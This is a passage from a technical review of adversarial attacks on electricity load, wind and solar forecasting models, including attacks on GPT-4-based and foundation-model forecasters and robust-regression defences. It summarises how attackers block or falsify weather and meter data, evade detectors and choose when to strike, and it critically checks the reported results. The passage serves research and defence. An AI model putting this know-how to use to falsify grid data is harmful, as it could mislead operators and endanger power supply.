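An attacker who intercepts a weather feed may find it easier to block a value than to replace it with a false one. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, studied attacks in which the attacker chooses which inputs go missing. They used four years of hourly load data from a metropolitan area. Their network's inputs were the date, time, air pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction and wind speed. The attacker could block any of the six weather inputs but not the date or time, which an operator can easily check.

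When a value is missing, the operator has to put something in its place. Write xᵢ for the true value of input i, cᵢ for the operator's replacement, and mᵢ for a variable that is 1 if the value arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The network then receives

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)cᵢ

and the attacker chooses the mᵢ to make the forecast as high or as low as possible, without blocking more than a set number of inputs.

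Xu and Teng solved this problem exactly, whereas the gradient methods in most attack studies only look for a good solution. Their network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum a and output z = max(0, a). If a is known to lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below zero and u above it, then a yes-or-no variable v turns each unit into a set of linear conditions:

z ≥ a,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ u × v,  z ≤ a − l × (1 − v),  v = 0 or 1

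These conditions force z to equal a when v is 1 and zero when v is 0. With every unit written this way, the whole attack becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem that commercial software can solve to the true optimum. This is practical because the network is small, with 70 such units. But with only six inputs to block, a computer could try all 64 combinations. The method is more useful for a forecaster with many inputs, or for finding the worst false values rather than the worst missing ones.

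Without an attack, the network had a MAPE of 6.07%, about four times that of the Swiss networks, probably in part because it did not use recent load. Blocking more inputs moved the forecast further, but blocking more than three added little. Even an attacker allowed to block all six usually did best by blocking three, because blocking the others would have pushed the forecast back. For a small share of hours, no combination of blocked inputs could lower the forecast.

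Xu and Teng also compared blocking with falsification, again using the exact method. They scaled each weather input to run from 0 to 1 and let a falsifying attacker change each one by up to a set limit. When the aim was to raise the forecast, blocking had about as much effect as falsification with a limit of 0.1, and falsification with higher limits had a much larger effect. When the aim was to lower the forecast, blocking with average values as replacements had more effect than falsification at every limit they considered realistic (up to 0.2).

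These limits can allow sizable changes. If the temperature in the record ranged over 40 degrees Celsius, a change of 0.1 would be 4 degrees, nearly twice the limit in the main Swiss tests. The strength of the blocking attack also depends on the operator handling missing data rather carelessly. Xu and Teng considered only two replacements, zero and the average over the whole dataset. On their scale, zero stands for the lowest value in the record, so an operator who filled in zeros would be replacing a missing summer temperature with the coldest one in the record. Averages did less damage, but even an average can be many degrees wrong in January. An operator would at least know that the data were missing, and could instead reuse the previous weather forecast or turn to another vendor.

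### Forecasting models trained on many series

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many unrelated series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use. It can then forecast a new series without further training. Other forecasters adapt a language model, for example by giving it past values as text and asking it for the next ones. Some companies sell access to such models. A subscription to TimeGPT, one such foundation model, cost $99 a month for 10,000 forecasts when researchers attacked it in 2025. An attacker can therefore easily run trial queries on a commercial model, which seems hard to do on an operator's in-house model.

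In the experiments below, these models forecast load from past load readings. An attacker therefore has to falsify those readings rather than weather forecasts, and doing so may require access to the utility's own data.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; presented at AISTATS 2025) describes an attack that uses only queries to the model. The attacker adds a small random signal to the past values, sees how the forecast changes, and uses this to estimate which way to move each value to make the forecast resemble random noise. Each change was limited to 2% of the average of the data. Liu and colleagues also tested random noise of the same size, a comparison missing from the Swiss study.

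None of the five datasets measured electricity demand on a grid. The closest were two sets of hourly readings from electricity transformers in China. On the second set, the attack raised the average error of a forecaster based on GPT-4 by 22%. Random noise, which takes no skill to produce, raised it by 13%, more than half as much. With another language model, LLaMa 2, random noise raised the average error slightly more than the attack did.

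Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters built on large models are generally less robust than smaller networks trained for the task. Their results on the two transformer datasets support this for GPT-4 but barely for TimeGPT. The attack raised TimeGPT's average error by 3% on one dataset and 5% on the other, compared with between 2% and 5% for two conventional networks.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, applied the same attack to real hourly demand data from PJM's Northern Illinois zone and from Romania. They mainly wanted to test a way of detecting attacks. The table gives average errors before and after the attack, on a standardised scale.

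| Model | Northern Illinois | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0.282 → 0.448 (+59%) | 0.154 → 0.423 (+175%) |
| TimeLLM, an adapted language model | 0.480 → 0.555 (+16%) | 0.403 → 0.534 (+33%) |
| TimesFM, Google's foundation model | 0.257 → 0.425 (+65%) | 0.208 → 0.397 (+91%) |

TimeLLM had the largest error both before and after the attack, although its error rose by the smallest percentage. The same absolute increase in error is a smaller percentage when the initial error is larger.

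The increases are much larger than on the transformer data, partly because the attacker could probably make larger changes. Ma and colleagues set the size of the change at 0.2, which would be ten times the limit in the earlier study if both used the same scale. They also made sure the attacks succeeded before testing their detector, so the figures do not estimate how often an attack would work.

An attacker with full access to TimesFM, a public model, used projected gradient descent to raise its average error on the Illinois data from 0.257 to 0.665. In another test, an attacker who queried the model raised the error to 0.403 by changing only 40% of the past readings, nearly as high as when all of them were changed.

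Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, compared six foundation models on eight datasets, including one with 370 series of electricity use. The models forecast the next 48 values from the previous 128. The next table shows how much each attack increased the average error on the electricity data, averaged over 16 combinations of the size and number of changes.

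| Model | Projected gradient descent | Query attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | +2,725% | +145% |
| TimeMoE | +19% | +37% |
| UniTS | +18% | 0% |
| Moirai | +31% | +6% |
| Chronos | not applicable | +5% |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | +53% |

TimesFM's normal error on these series was already 27% of the average load, so an increase of 2,725% would bring the average miss to more than seven times the load itself. No dispatcher would act on such a forecast. The figure therefore shows how unstable the model can be, but not how much harm an attacker could do unnoticed. An attack that moved the forecast by 10% would increase the error far less but might be far more useful to the attacker.

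Zhang and colleagues set the limit on changes to each reading at between 0.25 and 1 times the variance of the input series, so the changes were not always small. On data scaled to a variance of 1, the largest limit equals one standard deviation, or about 35% of the difference between the day's lowest and highest load if demand followed a smooth daily wave. The Illinois experiment used a later and larger version of TimesFM and probably smaller changes, which may explain why the same method multiplied the error there by only 2.6. Zhang and colleagues also found the larger version less vulnerable, although they suspect this was because its ordinary forecasts were worse.

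The low figures for some of the other models do not prove that those models are safe. An attacker with full access should be able to do at least as much damage as one who can only submit queries, yet against TimeMoE the query attack did more. TimeMoE passes each input through only some of its parts, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this disrupts the gradients the full-access attack relies on. Another method might therefore find harmful inputs that this one missed. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into discrete bins, so the gradient attack could not be used on them. The evidence of robustness is stronger for UniTS on the electricity data, where neither attack did much damage.

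When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the input from 128 to 512 past values and let the attacker change half of them, the error under the gradient attack grew more than sevenfold. Under the linear analysis, the largest possible shift would grow fourfold if the average weight per input stayed the same. Changes to the most recent readings had the most effect, which helps an attacker who has only just gained access.

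The study also tested targeted attacks. An attacker with gradient access could move TimesFM's forecast, on average, 58% to 80% of the way towards an upside-down, rescaled or slowly drifting version of the original. Changing only part of the forecast was much harder. When the target differed from the original only in the last quarter of the forecast period, the attack moved TimesFM's forecast 29% of the way to the target and Moirai's 1%, while the forecasts of TimeMoE and UniTS ended up further from the target than before. An attacker might therefore find it difficult to hide only the evening peak in these models' forecasts, even though overall errors are easy to cause.

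PJM and ERCOT describe forecasting systems made up of several purpose-built models, so these results matter more for a smaller company that rents a forecasting service.

### Attacking while the data arrive

Most of these experiments let the attacker see the complete input and change any part of it. A real attacker who falsifies meter readings as they arrive cannot change yesterday's readings without also breaking into the database, and does not know tomorrow's. Su and colleagues trace this practice to research on images, where an attacker can alter each picture separately.

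*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) states the restriction formally, for models that classify a series rather than forecast it. At time t, the attacker has seen the values up to t and needs d steps to calculate and deliver a change. The earliest value the attacker can alter is at t + d + 1, and the attacker must choose the change before seeing that value.

An attacker without access to stored data is severely restricted in falsifying load readings. In the main TimeGPT test on Illinois demand, the input was 480 hourly readings, or 20 days. To change all of them, such an attacker would have had to be present for the whole 20 days and choose the first false reading when almost all the others were still unknown. The restriction is much weaker for weather forecasts, because a vendor's forecast for all of tomorrow arrives at once and someone who controls the feed can adjust all 24 hours together.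 Even so, the Swiss experiment let the attacker change the temperature at every hour of the model's input, including hours for which the operator might already have stored the data.

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, designed an attack for data that arrive continuously. Their attacker knows the model's parameters but has only a limited stretch of recent data, and attacks fewer than 10% of time steps. Alongside each forecast, a second model produces a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. The attacker attacks when this interval is among roughly the widest tenth of recent intervals.

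They tested the method on minute-by-minute electricity use in one household and in 25 homes around Austin, Texas, using a network that forecasts one minute ahead. This is very different from forecasting a whole region's demand a day ahead. Household use jumps whenever somebody turns on an oven, but across a region such jumps largely cancel out. In the experiments described here, the only large-area demand data came from Switzerland, one metropolitan area, northern Illinois and Romania.

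Choosing when to attack raised the RMSE to as much as 2.17 times that of an existing attack on the single household, and 2.42 times on the Texas homes. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not give the error without any attack, so readers cannot tell from these multiples how much the attack increased the error.

There is also reason to doubt that timing made the attack itself so much stronger. The chosen minutes have wide prediction intervals, which the researchers take to mean that the model is most confident, but a wide interval normally means that it is uncertain. Forecasts for those minutes would probably have been worse than usual anyway, and the RMSE covers only the minutes under attack. The reported results support this doubt. For the household, using the fast gradient sign method, tripling the permitted change from 0.05 to 0.15 of the data's range doubled the error of the existing attack,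 from 0.117 to 0.237, but raised the error of the selective attack only from 0.253 to 0.297. If the false data had caused most of the selective attack's error, that error should have grown more, unless the attack had already reached its limit. Measuring the model's error in the same minutes without an attack would show which explanation is right.

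## Controlled experiments on wind and solar forecasters

The demand experiments left it unclear how much of each error came from a faulty model and how much from a sensible response to false weather. Wind forecasts make the two easier to separate because engineers know how a turbine responds to wind. A typical large turbine produces nothing below about 3 metres per second. Above that, its output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches full (rated) power at about 12 metres per second. In a severe storm, the turbine shuts down to protect itself. If output followed the cube exactly up to 12 metres per second, raising the wind speed by 0.5 metres per second would add about 2% of rated power at 5 metres per second, 9% at 10 and nothing at 15.

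Heinrich and colleagues derived their 10% limit on the effect of a 0.5 metre-per-second change in wind speed from the steepest part of the power curve of the Enercon E-115, a turbine common in Germany. The limit presumably excludes storm shutdown, when a small change in wind can switch a turbine between full output and none. Otherwise, the limit for each turbine also applies to a whole fleet. If a model responds to wind as turbines do, falsifying wind speeds by up to 0.5 metres per second can move its forecast by at most 10% of installed capacity, and so add at most 10 percentage points to its RMSE. A larger increase means that the model is more sensitive to wind than turbines are.

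### Ten Australian wind farms and all of Germany

The first of the study's two forecasting tasks used public data from the GEFCom2014 forecasting competition, covering ten Australian wind farms in 2012 and 2013. The researchers trained a separate LSTM for each farm to forecast its output over the next eight hours, using its output over the past 12 hours and the wind speeds predicted for the next eight.

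The second task was to forecast onshore wind output for all of Germany, also eight hours ahead. The researchers used a convolutional network, a design from image recognition that applies the same small filters to every part of a picture. For each hour, the network took in as input five hourly maps of predicted wind speed, each with 100 by 85 points spaced 10 kilometres apart. The maps came from the German weather service and covered January 2019 to June 2021. The researchers split this time span into eight overlapping periods and trained a separate model for each.

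The simulated attacker could change only the wind speeds. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same maximum size, trying 100 patterns on each forecast and keeping the most harmful. The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity. Its last row shows the normal error plus 10 points, the most that a physically correct response could add.

| | Single farms (LSTM) | Germany (convolutional network) |
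|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.90% | 5.24% |
| Random noise | 13.01% | 5.22% |
| Untargeted gradient attack | 15.30% | 46.18% |
| Physical ceiling | 22.90% | 15.24% |

The wind-farm models' error rose by 2.4 percentage points, which could simply be the correct response to slightly wrong wind data. The German model's error rose by 41 points, four times the most that the turbines' response to the altered wind could explain. For a 50-gigawatt fleet, that increase would raise the typical error from 2.6 to 23 gigawatts.

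Even the worst of 100 random noise patterns had almost no effect on the German model. An engineer who tested the model by adding such noise to its inputs would have judged it very robust. The linear analysis predicts this gap between the effects of random and deliberately chosen errors.

### Scoring a targeted attack

RMSE does not show how close a targeted attack came to the false forecast that the attacker wanted. Heinrich and colleagues therefore defined two scores, each running from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (unaffected). The performance robustness score (PRS) compares the error with and without the attack:

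PRS = exp(1 − error under attack / normal error)

The deformation robustness score (DRS) compares how far the forecast was from the attacker's target before and after:

DRS = exp(1 − distance before / distance after)

Any result above 1 counts as 1. The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low:

TARS = 2 × PRS × DRS / (PRS + DRS)

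Suppose a wind fleet produces 40% of its capacity every hour and the forecast without an attack is 45%. An attacker who wants a forecast of 75% raises it to 55%. The error grows from 5 to 15 points, so the PRS is exp(1 − 3) = 0.14. The distance to the target shrinks from 30 to 20 points, so the DRS is exp(1 − 1.5) = 0.61. The TARS is 0.22.

The researchers tried four target shapes: rising, falling, constant and zigzag output. The farm models' average TARS was between 0.86 and 0.90, and the German model's was 0.01 for the rising target and 0.00 for the others. The German model's DRS of 0.01 for the falling and constant targets means the attack moved the forecast more than four-fifths of the way to the target. The zigzag target also worked, although real output from turbines spread over a whole country would hardly jump up and down like that from hour to hour. The researchers included it only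 to see how freely an attacker could shape the forecast.

They also ran semi-targeted attacks, which aimed to push the forecast into one of four bands, each a quarter of capacity wide. The farm models scored between 0.78 and 0.84 and the German model between 0.01 and 0.10. The German model's highest score, 0.10, was for the lowest band, where its DRS was 0.59. That DRS is probably not due mainly to robustness, because the formula gives a DRS of 1 when a forecast already lies inside the attacker's band, and German wind output is often below a quarter of capacity.

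The PRS also measures damage relative to a model's normal error, so more accurate models get lower scores for the same added error. An attack that adds 5 percentage points of error gives a PRS of 0.68 for a model that normally misses by 12.9% and 0.39 for one that normally misses by 5.24%, although the grid operator faces the same extra error in both cases. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between the German and Australian results, but it could easily reverse a comparison between models with closer scores.

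### Whether the type of network explains the difference

It would be easy to conclude that LSTMs are safer than convolutional networks, but the two tasks differed in much besides the network.

The attacker could alter far more inputs in the German forecast than in the forecast for a single farm. An eight-hour forecast for one farm used eight wind speeds, and its other 12 inputs were output measurements that the attacker could not alter. Each hour of the German forecast used 42,500 wind speeds and no other inputs. Heinrich and colleagues point out that real forecasting systems also use maps of pressure, temperature and humidity, which would give an attacker still more inputs to alter.

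The amount of training data may matter as much. Each German model was trained on about five months of hourly data, or roughly 3,800 examples of 42,500 numbers each. That many examples can vary in at most 3,800 directions, so the data did not vary in more than 90% of the possible directions. Melamed and colleagues' theorem concerns this situation, though it does not carry over directly to a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights across the map. By contrast, each farm model had about 12,000 hours of data for only 20 inputs, which left far less room for arbitrary weights.

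Other results also count against the idea that LSTMs are inherently safe. In Chen and colleagues' Swiss demand experiment, false temperatures multiplied the LSTM's error by almost eight, about the same factor as for a plain feed-forward network. Heinrich and colleagues retrained the German network on attacked data without changing its design, and its error under attack fell to 7.77%.

A fair test would involve training both designs on the same farms with the same inputs, or giving the German network a few regional averages instead of full maps. The researchers suggest something close to the second option, forecasting individual farms with small, robust models and scaling the results up to the region. They leave open whether this would be as accurate as using maps.

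### Larger changes and high winds

Newer studies report large errors from attacks on wind forecasters, but some of these attacks also change the wind data much more. In *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked an LSTM that forecasts the output of one turbine, picked at random from the 134 in a public Chinese dataset with readings every ten minutes. Their method resembles projected gradient descent, but each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps so that one unusual gradient does not misdirect the search.

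At the largest limit, an attack with full knowledge of the model brought the MAPE to 49% when pushing the forecast up and 40% when pushing it down. An attack designed on a substitute network, without access to the real one, reached about 34%. Min and colleagues stress that their method is stealthier than the fast gradient sign method because it alters the data less, but it still changed the wind speed by 21% on average, compared with 27% for the older method. In a wind of 8 metres per second, 21% is about 1.7 metres per second, more than three times the limit in the German experiment.

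Turbine physics alone could explain errors of this size. In the cubic part of the power curve, a wind speed 21% too high means about 77% more power, and one 21% too low means about half as much. The errors in the attacked forecasts were smaller than that. The comparison is rough, because the network uses recent measurements and the turbine would not always have been in the cubic range. Still, the result is consistent with a model that is no more sensitive to wind speed than the physics implies. Raising every wind speed by 21% would show whether carefully chosen changes cause larger errors than a uniform increase.

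The power curve also suggests that a forecaster should be most vulnerable in fairly strong winds, where the curve is steepest. Kortmann and Cramer cite Yang and colleagues (2024), who found wind forecasting models especially prone to attack in high winds, but the power curve cannot explain this result because the networks in that study forecast wind speed, not power. The networks may have had few examples of strong winds to learn from, since such winds are fairly rare. The effect on the grid would also depend on wind speed. An error of 1 metre per second matters a great deal at 10 metres per second but not at 15, when turbines are at full output either way. It matters again near the shutdown speed, where an attacker could make a forecaster miss the sudden loss of a whole wind farm's output or predict a loss that does not happen.

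Heinrich and colleagues' attacker did not alter the farms' own output records. Zhang, Lin and Wang (2020), in *Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks*, had earlier used the same competition's data to compare the effects of false output records and false weather data. They put random false values into the training data and did not search for the most harmful ones. The average error score of three probabilistic forecasters (which predict a range of outcomes) rose by 27% to 39% with false values throughout the output records, but by less than 3% with false values throughout the wind-speed data. Part of the reason may be that a model trained on false wind speeds learns to rely on them less, whereas false output records change the values it is learning to predict. For this kind of tampering, the farm's own meters need at least as much protection as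 the weather feed.

An attacker may also have to evade an automatic detector. In *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to do this. The detector is a network that tries to reconstruct the weather data from neighbouring time periods and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of tampering. The attack searches for false weather data that harms the forecast and is also easy to reconstruct, with a single coefficient balancing the two aims. This assumes that the attacker knows which detector the operator uses.

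### Solar forecasts

A solar panel's output is roughly proportional to the sunlight that reaches it, so a sunlight forecast that is 10% too high produces a power forecast about 10% too high. The same error in wind speed makes a wind power forecast about 33% too high. Clouds are the difficult part of a solar forecast to predict. Some solar forecasters take cloud cover or sunlight directly from a weather model, and others have to infer them from different variables.

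The forecaster attacked by Tang (2021), in *Lasso Based Schemes for Solar Energy Forecasting*, a dissertation at Auburn University, was of the second kind. It predicted sunlight at a solar plant in Zhejiang, China, every 15 minutes from nine inputs: temperature, pressure, humidity, wind speed, wind direction, month, day, hour and minute. Tang trained a neural network on data from 2019 and tested it on the first week of 2020. The attacker could change each input by up to 1% of its range. The RMSE, in watts per square metre, was:

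| | RMSE |
|---|---|
| No attack | 21.0 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 49.7 |
| Projected gradient descent | 94.2 |

These averages include the night, when both the forecast and the true value were zero. With about ten hours of daylight in early January, the daytime error under the stronger attack would have been about 146 watts per square metre, up from about 33.

The changes behind these errors were tiny. If temperatures at the plant ranged over 40 degrees Celsius, a 1% change is 0.4 degrees, and next-day weather forecasts are often further off than that. Since the network worked adequately with real weather forecasts in the test, most of the error must come from the particular combination of changes. Tang did not confirm this by testing random changes of the same size. The 2026 study *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* instead examines how solar forecasters respond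 to the ordinary errors of weather models.

Several details make the figures hard to apply to a real forecaster. The attack altered the month, day, hour and minute along with the weather. No operator gets the date from an outside supplier, and a month of 1.1 would be an obvious sign of tampering. The attacked network also forecast negative sunlight at times, so replacing negative values with zero would have removed part of the error. The reported settings for projected gradient descent, 40 steps of 0.01% each, could not have moved any input by more than 0.4% of its range. That is less than half the change used by the single-step method, yet the error was nearly twice as large. This could happen if the network's output changes very sharply with small changes in input, but the reported settings may also be wrong.

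Tang then fed the false data to a LASSO regression, a method that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs, often to zero. The attack had been designed on the neural network, but it still raised the regression's error on the Zhejiang data from 24.7 to 73.6 watts per square metre. In a similar test on daily averages from Amherst, Massachusetts, with five weather inputs, the error rose from 14.0 to 91.2 with a limit of 1% and to 157.0 with a limit of 2%.

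This transfer is much stronger than Su and colleagues found between recent forecasting networks, and the Amherst figures look doubtful. To raise the error from 14.0 to 91.2, the false data must have moved the typical forecast by at least 77 watts per square metre. If changing the inputs by 1% of their range does that, changing them all by their full range would, at the same slope, move the forecast by 7,700 watts per square metre. The brightest days in the Amherst record averaged about 400. A regression with such steep slopes seems unlikely to forecast as accurately as this one did on unaltered data, so the false changes may have been larger on the regression's scale than the stated 1%.

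Attackers can find harmful changes without using gradients. In *Investigation of Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability in Smart Grids*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) attacked solar radiation forecasting models with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the error varies with the input and uses it to choose the next change to try. They let the attacker change only part of the input and report that changes too small to notice still caused large errors. They also tested whether false data created to attack one model worked against others.

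Solar forecasters increasingly use several kinds of data. Liu, Zang and colleagues study attacks on such systems in *Robust Photovoltaic Power Forecasting Against Multi-Modal Adversarial Attack via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In principle, a second kind of data could expose a false value in the first, for example when a satellite image shows heavy cloud and the weather feed predicts bright sun. But a network that merges the two without comparing them lacks this protection and has more inputs for an attacker to alter.

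### Night, clear skies and other physical limits

Solar forecasts are subject to stricter limits than wind forecasts. The sun's position can be calculated for any place and time, which gives a good estimate of the sunlight that would arrive under a clear sky. Solar output at night is impossible, and a daytime forecast well above the clear-sky estimate is suspect, although reflections from the edges of clouds can push sunlight above that estimate for a few minutes.

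The attacks on Tang's network happened to pass the night test because they left the forecasts of zero output from dusk to dawn unchanged. The network had probably learned that weather doesn't affect solar output after dark, which would leave the attacker no gradient to follow. Tang notes that the unchanged zeros make the false forecasts harder to spot by eye.

Kortmann and Cramer attacked their price model, which takes a solar forecast as an input, and the attack produced positive solar values at night. They removed these values and set negative values for wind, solar or demand to zero, because either would have revealed the attack. A check for solar output at night therefore catches careless attackers but barely hinders one who makes these corrections.

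The clear-sky limit is more useful because it restricts what an attacker can do on a given day. If the unaltered forecast is for full sun, the attacker can only lower it, and if it is for heavy cloud, the attacker can do little except raise it. On days of broken cloud, almost any value between the full-sun and heavy-cloud levels is believable. Unaltered forecasts are also wrong most often on those days, so a false one would attract less attention.

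### Where the attacker gets in

In most of these experiments, the attacker falsifies the weather data just before it enters the forecasting model. In *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023), by Ruan, Wang and colleagues, the attacker tampers with weather forecasts that a wind or solar forecaster downloads from an outside service. The researchers treat the trained network as a constraint in an optimisation problem. Xu and Teng could solve such a problem exactly for their small demand network, but Ruan, Wang and colleagues used an algorithm that gets close to the worst case step by step. They then fed the false forecasts into a simulated power grid, where the errors caused heavy economic losses.

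When a forecaster covers many wind and solar plants, an attacker can also choose whether the errors at different plants cancel or add up. *Assessment of spatiotemporally coordinated cyberattacks on renewable energy forecasting*, by Ruan, Yang and colleagues, studies attacks coordinated across places and times. This coordination matters more to a grid operator than the error at any one plant, because the operator has to cover only the total error.

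*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* argues that earlier attacks on renewable forecasts assumed too much access, because they let the attacker directly alter a forecasting system's output or the historical generation data. It also says that each attack had a single aim and covered a limited region. The study's own attacker falsifies the observations that go into an AI weather model, without touching the power forecaster or its data feed. The resulting false weather forecast would reach every power forecaster that uses the model, and would arrive as a genuine forecast from a trusted supplier. But the attacker would have less control over the result, because the changes must survive the weather model, any averaging with other vendors' forecasts, and then the power model. None of the wind and solar experiments described here tested a false observation through all of these steps.

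## Benchmarks of statistical and machine-learning forecasters on corrupted data

Most of the attacks described so far use a small change chosen to do as much harm as possible. In a separate group of studies, which began slightly earlier, researchers change a random share of the past records by a large percentage, without optimising the changes. They then fit several forecasting models to the corrupted history and compare their forecasts. This is poisoning rather than evasion, and it resembles a fault or crude tampering more than a skilled attack. The studies' robustness rankings therefore may not show which models are secure against skilled attacks.

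### Four models and a falsified history

In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) multiplied randomly chosen load records by random factors, then forecast load a year ahead with each of four models. The models used the actual weather, so weather forecast errors did not affect the results. The data came from GEFCom2012, a forecasting competition that released several years of hourly load and temperature for 20 zones.

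Support vector regression held up best, with linear regression close behind, a neural network third and fuzzy regression last. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts when the corruption was large. Support vector regression ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of a wildly false record. Standard fuzzy regression fits a band that must cover every past record, so a single extreme record can stretch it. This may explain why fuzzy regression came last.

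### How robust regression limits the pull of a false record

Ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared residuals, a residual being the gap between a record and the model's fit. Under squared loss, a record ten times as far from the fit pulls on it ten times as hard. Robust regression uses a loss that grows more slowly. With r for the residual and c for a threshold, the main options are:

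- Squared loss, r²/2: the pull grows with r without limit.
- Absolute loss, |r|: every record pulls equally hard, however far away it is.
- Huber loss, r²/2 up to c and c|r| − c²/2 beyond it: the pull grows until the residual reaches c, then stays constant.
- Bisquare loss: the pull grows at first, then falls back to zero for distant records.
- Trimmed loss: squared loss after dropping the records with the largest residuals.

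Suppose demand in the same hour of five similar days was 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 MW, and the model only has to learn a typical value. An attacker raises the last record by 50%, to 1,530 MW. Squared loss gives the mean, which rises from 1,000 to 1,102 MW. Absolute loss gives the median, which stays at 1,000 MW. Huber loss with a threshold of 30 MW gives 1,002.5 MW, and dropping the most distant record and averaging the rest gives 995 MW.

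These methods work only if most of the records are true. If the attacker raises the last three records by 50%, to 1,500, 1,515 and 1,530 MW, the median becomes 1,500 MW and the mean becomes 1,303 MW. The record furthest from that mean is the true 980 MW, so a program that starts from the mean and trims the worst record would discard it.

### Robust methods on the competition data

*Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018), a follow-up to the 2018 benchmark by the same team, compares three robust regressions and reports that the one with absolute loss did best. The team found no ready-made software that could fit a model with hundreds of parameters with absolute loss, so they wrote the problem as a linear program.

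In *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (2022), Luo, Hong and colleagues then compared five methods on the total load of the competition's zones. They trained each method on data from 2005 and 2006 and tested it on 2007, using the same 289 calendar and temperature variables. The newest method, a weighted support vector regression, first fits an absolute-loss regression and then gives less weight to records whose residuals are unusual in size.

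In the main test, the researchers raised the falsified records by an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The table gives the MAPE, averaged over ten random selections, for each share of records they falsified.

| Method | None | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5.2% | 17.4% | 22.7% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
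| Bisquare regression | 5.3% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 21.9% | 29.2% | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| Absolute-loss regression | 5.3% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 31.2% | 39.6% |
| Support vector regression | 6.3% | 6.9% | 8.9% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 28.7% | 37.3% |
| Weighted support vector regression | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 9.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |

Much of this arises because linear regression estimates a mean, while absolute-loss regression estimates a median. Linear regression's forecasts therefore rise by roughly the average false addition. Raising 40% of the records by an average of 50% adds 20% overall, and the error was 17.4%. Raising 90% of them adds 45%, and the error was 42.0%. Absolute-loss regression should fail once more than half of all records are too high. Given the spread of changes, about 84% of the falsified records went up and the rest went down, so about half of all records were too high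 when 60% were falsified. The error of absolute-loss regression jumped at that share.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the weighted method keeps the error below 10% even when 70% of the records rise by an average of 50%. But this depends on the false changes being widely scattered, and an attacker who can rewrite most of a utility's history has no reason to scatter them. When the standard deviation of the increases was 25 points instead of 50, the error was 28.3%, not much better than linear regression's 32.4%. Consistent false values are harder to tell from true ones than scattered values are, because they look like a second plausible history. The bisquare method had a similar weakness. It coped with scattered increases to 40% of the records, but when the researchers lowered 40% of them by exactly half, its error was 20.4%.

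Widening the standard deviation to 150 points reduced the weighted method's error to 6.6%. But in that test, about one in six falsified records would have shown negative demand, which the simplest check would catch.

The models' ranking also depends on the direction of the changes. When the researchers altered 70% of the records by up to 90%, with increases and decreases equally likely, linear regression had an error of 6.9% and support vector regression had an error of 9.8%, the reverse of their order in the 2018 benchmark.

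Robust methods helped in only one of two further tests. When 5% of the records rose by an average of 200%, as a faulty meter might cause, linear regression's error nearly doubled to 10.0%, while the other four methods stayed between 5.2% and 6.2%. When every record changed, by an average of 15%, all five methods had errors between 11.3% and 12.8%. The robust methods had no true records left to rely on, and none of the false ones stood out much.

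The weighted method also did well on New England load data, where it had the lowest error in all eight zones when 70% of the records were lowered by an average of 30%. Luo and colleagues did not falsify temperatures or dates, and they say their method may not withstand such attacks.

### Choosing how many records to distrust

A robust method needs a rule for deciding which residuals are too large. The usual form of Huber regression estimates the spread of the residuals by dividing their median absolute value by 0.6745, which is appropriate if the errors are normally distributed. Records within 1.345 spreads of the fit get full weight, and more distant ones get less. The program refits and reweights until the estimates converge. If an attacker falsifies many records, the estimated spread grows, the threshold rises with it, and false records keep more of their weight.

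Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, replaced this rule with one that always reduces the weight of a fixed share of records, such as the 30% with the largest residuals. They tested it on the GEFCom2012 data against random changes and against "ramping" attacks, which gradually raise a run of consecutive records and then let them fall back. Their method had a much lower MAPE than standard Huber regression when the attack affected many records or changed them a lot. The benefit was less clear when the false records were too low.

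The forecaster has to set that share in advance, without knowing how much of the history is false. Jiao and colleagues later moved to an adaptive method that trims records according to their residuals, in *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression* (2022). *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks* (VandenHeuvel, Wu and Wang, 2023) reports that methods generally do much better when they set such tuning values from the data.

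Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, take a different approach, called SARM. Their model can explain away a record's residual r with a correction z, but at a cost. It minimises

½ Σ (r − z)² + δ Σ |z| / |r|

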